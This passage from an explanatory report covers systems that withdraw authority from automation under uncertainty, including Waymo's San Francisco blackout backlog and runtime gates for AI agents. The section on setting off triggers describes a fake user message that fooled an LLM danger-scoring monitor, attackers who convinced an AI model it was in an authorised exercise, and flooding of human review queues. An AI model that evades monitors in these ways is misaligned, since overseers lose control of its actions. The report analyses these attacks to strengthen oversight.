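These groups differ in age and experience, so their figures don't allow a fair comparison of the pumps. A trial called FLAIR compared the two generations directly. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that the newer system sent fewer alerts and kept glucose in range for longer, with a similar amount of time at dangerously low levels. Medtronic had therefore reduced the demands on users without an obvious loss of safety. The calibration-free sensor probably helped most with exits, because it removed one of the reasons for them. Making the pump more tolerant of poor readings would have been riskier.

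### When every car asks at once

A pump user looks after one machine, while remote staff for driverless cars look after a whole fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They answer questions when a car sends one, but do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. This arrangement can work well if the cars need help at different times.

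On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company adopted these checks out of caution when it was starting out. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests caused a backlog.

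Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first traffic lights failed around noon and caused little trouble for hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, and at about 5:55 the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Ordinary traffic jams, rather than dark signals, caused some of these stops. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, later reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, confusing the number of stops with the number of cars.

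SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve stuck Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and that cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The city's emergency director said at a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. The overload had spread from the cars' requests to the phone line for reporting stuck cars.

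In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually continued by itself, so many of the requests for help may have been false trips. Waymo says that nobody can tell whether a car needed help without examining each stop. Hundreds of unnecessary requests, each taking a minute of someone's time, can delay the answer to a necessary one.

A simple calculation shows how suddenly this can happen. The rates are invented because, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often remote staff step in. In this example, ten staff share one queue and each request takes a minute on average, so the team can answer ten a minute. The first three waits in the table come from the standard queueing formula for requests that arrive at random and vary in length.

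| Requests per minute | Average wait for an answer |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 seconds |
| 9 | 40 seconds |
| 9.5 | 1 minute 39 seconds |
| 15 | Grows for as long as the surge lasts |

In the last row, the backlog grows at

arrival rate − service rate = 15 − 10 = 5 requests a minute.

After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 15 minutes. If requests then fall back to six a minute, the team clears the backlog at four a minute, which takes another 37 minutes. On a street, the backlog could also make itself worse, because stopped cars cause congestion, which can lead other cars to request help.

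A team close to its limit is also sensitive to small changes in the work. Ten staff can just cope with nine requests a minute. If a new display gave them more to read and each check took 70 seconds, they could answer only 8.6 a minute, and the queue would keep growing. The extra looking time that Tsai and colleagues measured would matter much more to such a team than to a pharmacist with time to spare. Under the cost rule, each deferral also raises the cost of deferring for everyone behind it in the queue.

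### Designing a better handover

Defenders of human fallbacks can reply that these were design failures, which can be fixed. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist, called the San Francisco episode an apparent "operational management failure". Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights. Its staff can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. One human decision then replaces hundreds, which helps far more than answering each request a little faster, but a mistake in that decision affects every car in the area.

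The alternative is to employ spare staff. To keep up with 15 requests a minute, the team in the example would need at least 16 people, ten of whom would have nothing to do at the usual six a minute. A company has little reason to pay for that if a delay mostly harms other road users. Limiting the number of requests, as the attention budget did in the grid competition, would shorten the queue but leave some cars without an answer.

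What a car does while it waits also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, has called for a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the state a driverless car should reach when it cannot finish a trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith says the San Francisco jams show why one is needed. A 15-minute wait at the kerb is a nuisance, but people can die if the car is blocking a fire engine.

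Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast things go wrong. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If it isn't, but the process can be left alone for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. When there is less time, operators can gain some by using responses they have practised until they are automatic. The grid competition's ideal warning of 35 minutes is close to the time Bainbridge's operators spent preparing for a shift, but neither figure comes from a test of how much warning a person needs.

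Bainbridge suggests that operators practice by controlling the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or by using a simulator where that is impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training should teach general ways of solving problems as well as set responses. The training is expensive, and hardest to justify where automation seldom fails, even though operators there get the least practice in their ordinary work.

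Some failures develop within seconds, too fast for any person to respond, however well trained or informed. Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response to these failures, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the system.

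## Proposals and laws that would make withdrawal of authority a general rule

Several proposals from 2026 go further than Bainbridge and would have any autonomous system lose permissions automatically whenever the evidence supporting them weakens.

David Forbes stated the principle in a series of papers and a self-published engineering dissertation on Zenodo, an open research archive. In Forbes's account, a system's authority must have explicit bounds, shrink under uncertainty and never grow by default. Some critical actions also need a quorum, meaning that several parties must agree first. Forbes argues that systems that cannot refuse, wait or give up authority "fail by continuing", and treats refusing to act without sufficient authority as correct behaviour, not a malfunction.

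Knight Capital's order router failed in this way. In the Iberian grid failure, however, power plants made the overvoltage worse by disconnecting. Forbes's principle is therefore much stronger for actions that harm others than for services that others depend on.

Forbes deliberately left implementation out of the papers, which contain no thresholds or algorithms that anyone could test. They are meant to establish the terminology and to serve as prior art, a public record that makes it harder for someone else to patent the idea.

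### Losing authority quickly and regaining it slowly

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, has concentrated on restoring authority after it has been withdrawn. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, Oktenli describes a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area before diving onto a target. Its radio link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and the software correctly withdraws permission to attack. If the software then restores full permission just because the link briefly returns, it gives that moment of good data more weight than the half minute of bad data before it.

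Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Engineers call this kind of asymmetry, in which the threshold for regaining a state is stricter than the threshold for losing it, *hysteresis*. Honda's cruise control, which cancels and resumes at different speeds, is an example. Oktenli's *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*, a design for a small robot vehicle, applies hysteresis to a trust score between 0 and 1 that falls when the sensors disagree. The rover loses authority when the score drops below 0.6. It can regain authority only when the score is above 0.8 and a waiting time set by the designer has passed.

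The table shows the effect on an invented series of scores, with a waiting time of three seconds.

| Second | Trust score | One threshold, 0.6 | Two thresholds, 0.6 and 0.8 | Two thresholds, score above 0.8 for 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | Full | Full | Full |
| 1 | 0.55 | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| 2 | 0.65 | Full | Reduced | Reduced |
| 3 | 0.58 | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
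| 4 | 0.82 | Full | Full | Reduced |
| 5 | 0.57 | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| 6 | 0.83 | Full | Full | Reduced |
| 7 | 0.84 | Full | Full | Reduced |
| 8 | 0.86 | Full | Full | Reduced |
| 9 | 0.85 | Full | Full | Full |

With one threshold, the rover's authority changes six times in nine seconds. A second threshold cuts this to four, and the waiting time cuts it to two.

The rover's design also forbids more than two changes in any ten seconds. This limit would be dangerous if it applied to contractions. With two thresholds and no waiting time, the contraction at second 5 is the third change, so the limit would block it and leave the rover with full authority at a score of 0.57. Only restorations should count towards such a limit.

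Authority can also return in stages, as in a reopening auction whose price range widens step by step. Oktenli's *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026) returns authority in four phases, depending on the trend in sensor trust, whether the audit log is intact, whether an operator has confirmed the recovery, whether the anomaly has cleared, and how long the system has been locked out.

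All the results so far come from simulations. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, Oktenli's proposal to the US defence research agency DARPA, reports 350 simulated runs in which 3.4% of actions were unsafe, compared with 42.3% with a simple on-off threshold and 18.7% with an older method that switches to a backup controller. The proposed physical trial would count an action as unsafe if it exceeded the speed or turning limit for the rover's current level of authority. If the simulations used the same definition, they show that the software obeys its own limits, which is less useful than knowing how often the rover would hit something.

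Slow restoration also has drawbacks. After a brief fault, the data centres in Virginia recovered deliberately and stayed off the grid for hours, which prolonged the imbalance. Oktenli accepts that the right rule varies and wants requirements to specify a process instead of a single number. Meta (2026) describes a compromise in its privacy infrastructure. A controller moves from normal operation to conserving resources and then to pausing. It recovers automatically when conditions improve, but if a systemic fault repeats, it halts until a person takes over.

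### Three designs for AI agents

In aviation, runtime assurance means monitoring a complex controller and overriding it when it is about to do something unsafe. The US Air Force Research Laboratory cites Auto GCAS as an example, which takes control of an aircraft to keep it from hitting the ground. Three designs from 2026 apply related ideas to AI agents.

An invented example helps compare them. A hospital's purchasing agent, which may pay up to $5,000 without approval, is about to pay a supplier $4,800. Its fraud report on the supplier's account is out of date, and the agent has already made four identical payments to that account today.

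**Runtime assurance contracts.** Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a contract that first gives each action one of three verdicts: allow, require review or deny. The $4,800 payment gets "allow", and a $6,000 payment might get "require review". An allowed action must then pass every mandatory check, or gate:

permit = (next step is "act") AND gate 1 passes AND gate 2 passes AND …

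The minimum set has six gates, which check that the action is within bounds, the information is fresh, the records are complete, the software component is eligible for the task, any required reviewer is available, and no earlier failure is unresolved. An unknown result counts as a failure, so the stale fraud report blocks the payment and the agent has to fetch a new report. If an action needs review and no qualified person can respond before the deadline, the system defers or stops. It never treats silence as approval, which would matter in an overload like Waymo's in San Francisco.

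Zabolotnii contrasts this with adding up risk scores. One software vendor's example assigns weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 to three risks and blocks an action when the total reaches 0.6. Even when the most heavily weighted risk is certain, it adds only 0.45, so it can't block the action on its own. If each risk is either present or absent, the sum always gives the same result as the gates only when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25.

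The tests used file changes proposed by a coding agent. Of 63 changes that the system should have blocked, the vendor's settings let through 56 and the gates let through none. Until Zabolotnii fixed the checks, the gates let through 7 of 24 other changes that needed human review. An AI model from another company then wrote new cases without seeing the gates, and 35 of its 79 bad changes got past them. Some of those were harmless placeholders or outside what the gates were meant to catch, but the gates still missed 16 of the 62 that remained. A well-tuned weighted score missed the same cases because it used the same detectors. The results support strict gates over a badly set score, but neither method can act on a problem that no detector picks up.

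**Authority rebuilt before each action.** Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, is concerned with permission that was valid when the system granted it but has since expired. Immediately before each action, the software works out which facts the permission depends on and checks them again. It then reaches one of three outcomes:

- *Execute* if every required fact is available, reliable and consistent with the others, and the rules allow the action.
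- *Deny* if the facts are equally good but the rules forbid the action.
- *Halt* if any required fact is missing, too uncertain or contradictory.

In Fernandez's illustration, a fact's uncertainty must be no higher than 0.2. If the old fraud report has an uncertainty of 0.35, the agent halts, obtains a new report with an uncertainty of 0.1, and pays. If the payment were above the agent's limit, the result would be "deny", and a newer report would not change it. Keeping "halt" separate from "deny" is useful because the agent can then determine whether to look for more information or give up. COMPOSER's alerts make no similar distinction between a low score and no score.

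Fernandez proves that the software never acts without valid authority, and that it resumes once the missing facts become available. The proof holds only if the uncertainty figures and the list of required facts are correct. If the system wrongly gives the stale report an uncertainty of 0.1, the payment goes through. Fernandez provides pseudocode but no experiments.

**Adaptive governance.** Neither of those designs necessarily notices the four earlier payments. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, describe RiskGate, which looks at an agent's behaviour over time. It allows an action only if

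S ≥ U + SB + RG + ε.

S estimates the agent's capacity to act correctly. U measures how far its behaviour has drifted from normal, SB measures unequal treatment of different groups, and RG measures how much riskier an action is as part of a sequence than it looks alone. ε is a safety margin. Suppose S is 0.8, U is 0.1, SB is 0.05 and ε is 0.1.

| Payment | RG | Right-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
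| First of the day | 0.05 | 0.30 | Allow |
| Fifth identical payment | 0.60 | 0.85 | Block |

Splitting a large transfer into small ones is a common way to avoid detection, so a person should look at the fifth payment. The other designs could catch it too, but only if someone had written a check for repeated payments.

RiskGate also predicts trouble by extending the recent trend in the gap between capacity and risk. If an index of that gap falls from 0.5 to 0.4 over 20 actions, it would reach zero after another 80 at the same rate. The automatic controller can tighten the agent's limits or stop it, but only something outside the controller, in practice a person, can loosen those limits. This prevents an attacker from gradually teaching the controller to be more lenient. But restrictions caused by false alarms also accumulate, so an agent that nobody reviews may end up unable to do anything.

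Marín and Chaudhary prove that the controller always has a permissible move, but the proof counts stopping as one, so it doesn't guarantee that equipment other systems depend on will keep running. They also say the design prefers false alarms to missed dangers, yet the part that learns its thresholds has a penalty of 2 for a false alarm and 1 for a missed anomaly. Taken at face value, those penalties would push it to prefer missed anomalies. They have written the software and traced two attacks through it mathematically, but left measurements of its performance for later work.

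Much of this literature is at a similar stage. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) classifies claims as guaranteed by design, argued, set as targets or measured, and lists no figures as measured.

### Automatic downgrades in hospital coordination

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to hospital paperwork, such as finding a nursing-home place for a patient who is ready to leave. A language model drafts each step, for example a referral. Separate software with fixed rules then checks privacy and permissions, the evidence for each claim, hospital policy, completeness, and who is responsible. It approves the draft, requires a revision, vetoes it or escalates it to a person. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until a clinician signs them.

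Where a rule depends on a judgement about a patient, ClinGuard uses measurements where possible. For example, it might check whether average blood pressure has stayed below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes, rather than ask a model whether the patient is unstable. If it has to interpret free text, low confidence leads to revision or escalation. The suggested starting threshold for confidence is 0.9, with higher values for actions that are hard to undo. If staff override the system too often, the hospital can test a different threshold in the background, but clinicians must review it before it is used.

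ClinGuard also has a slower trigger based on results. It tracks delays, errors caught and differences between patient groups. The AI earns autonomy separately for each type of task, so good results on routine referrals would not justify more freedom with medicines. If results worsen, a "circuit breaker" automatically reduces that autonomy, a rule that Utah's prescription pilot lacks.

A trigger based on results cannot prevent the first errors, because it activates only after they have been observed. It may also be slow to activate where serious errors are rare, as in the prescription pilot. The checks before each action are therefore still necessary.

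Wu and colleagues have demonstrated parts of ClinGuard on old hospital records but not in live care, and they claim no benefit to patients or staff yet. They propose a pilot at Duke University. The pilot should count false trips as well as errors caught. They point out that a related system stopped all 162 staged attacks in a demonstration, but nobody tested it on harmless messages, so it might have blocked many of those too.

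### Setting off a trigger on purpose

If poor information makes a system lose authority, an opponent can disable the system by spoiling its information. Oktenli considers this objection for weapons, where an enemy who knows the rule could jam an area continuously and be safe there. Oktenli replies that keeping full authority would not defeat the jamming and would only let the weapon attack on bad evidence. Oktenli proposes that designers instead decide in advance on a "degraded-mode floor", a set of useful functions that the weapon keeps when it loses others. A weapon that may no longer attack could still navigate, track a target, relay data or return to base. It might also keep permission to attack certain targets if several independent sensors on board agree.

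This reply is persuasive about limiting the damage, but it does not remove the enemy's advantage, because an enemy who only wants to stop the weapon from firing succeeds even if it flies home safely. A floor may work better outside war. A purchasing agent that loses permission to pay can still prepare invoices for a person to approve, and grid equipment's ride-through duty is a floor of sorts.

Brief interference can require fewer resources than constant jamming and be harder to locate. If one clean reading restores full permission, an enemy can choose when the weapon may act by switching the jammer on and off. A waiting time makes this harder, but also lets a short burst of jamming disable the weapon for longer. With a waiting time of 30 seconds, a one-second burst every 30 seconds would keep it disabled indefinitely. Requiring agreement between independent sensors, or fresh approval from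 an operator, avoids that weakness but requires more equipment or more work for people.

An attacker may instead want to prevent a trigger from activating. Zabolotnii describes a research system in which a language model scored an agent's actions for danger and held any action scoring 3 or more out of 10 until a person decided whether to allow it. When researchers inserted a fake message from the user, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score fell below the threshold of 3. The attack worked because the model judged the action using the same text that contained the fake message.

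Oktenli draws a similar lesson in another Modern War Institute article, about a 2025 cyberattack on roughly 30 organisations. The attackers had persuaded an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. Oktenli concludes that the final check on permission should sit outside the model, where an attacker's arguments cannot influence it. Such a check still needs trustworthy measurements, because it will let the action through if it relies on a manipulated score.

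An attacker could also target the human reviewers in a design that escalates doubtful cases, by submitting hundreds of such cases to fill their queue. Zabolotnii's contract would then defer or stop legitimate work as well. This is safer than approving everything, but it lets the attacker shut down the service. Separate queues for urgent work and limits on how many reviews one source can request would reduce the harm.

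### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest law on the subject. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in electricity supply and many AI-based medical devices. Stock-trading programs are not on its high-risk list, though separate rules cover them.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or override an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. For most remote biometric identification, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults, which providers may achieve through backup or fail-safe plans. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must monitor it and suspend its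 use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

None of these provisions requires a system to lose authority automatically when its confidence falls or its information is missing. A person has to press the stop button, an organisation has to decide on suspension, and fail-safe plans are only one permitted way to achieve resilience. The two-person rule is a fixed cap that applies however good the evidence is. A provider could well use automatic contraction to meet these duties, and a system that acts within seconds may be hard to make compliant any other way. But the Act leaves that choice to the provider, as part of its design and risk assessment.

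The main high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The August 2026 date did not change for duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI, according to Autonomous Signal's *The Permission Problem* (2026).

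American guidance comes closer to contraction, but it is voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the standards institute NIST published in 2023, says a system should be able to fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. It also calls for ways to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from several other countries published principles for using AI in the control systems of critical infrastructure. The principles recommend human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms so that an AI failure does not disrupt essential operations. Neither document prescribes a trigger for withdrawing authority or a rule for restoring it.

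The US military has a more specific policy. According to Oktenli, under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 an autonomous weapon should end an engagement or get further input from an operator if it cannot complete the engagement within its limits of time, place and operating conditions. This policy automatically reduces the weapon's authority, with an operator as the fallback, but it covers only weapons and does not specify what evidence should restore the permission.

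Some binding civilian rules require authority to contract automatically, such as the throttle on European trading algorithms and the market-wide halts on US stock exchanges, but each applies to a single sector. These rules specify a quantity to measure and the action that follows, which would be hard to do in a general law on AI. A general duty to withdraw under uncertainty could also conflict with the grid's ride-through rules.
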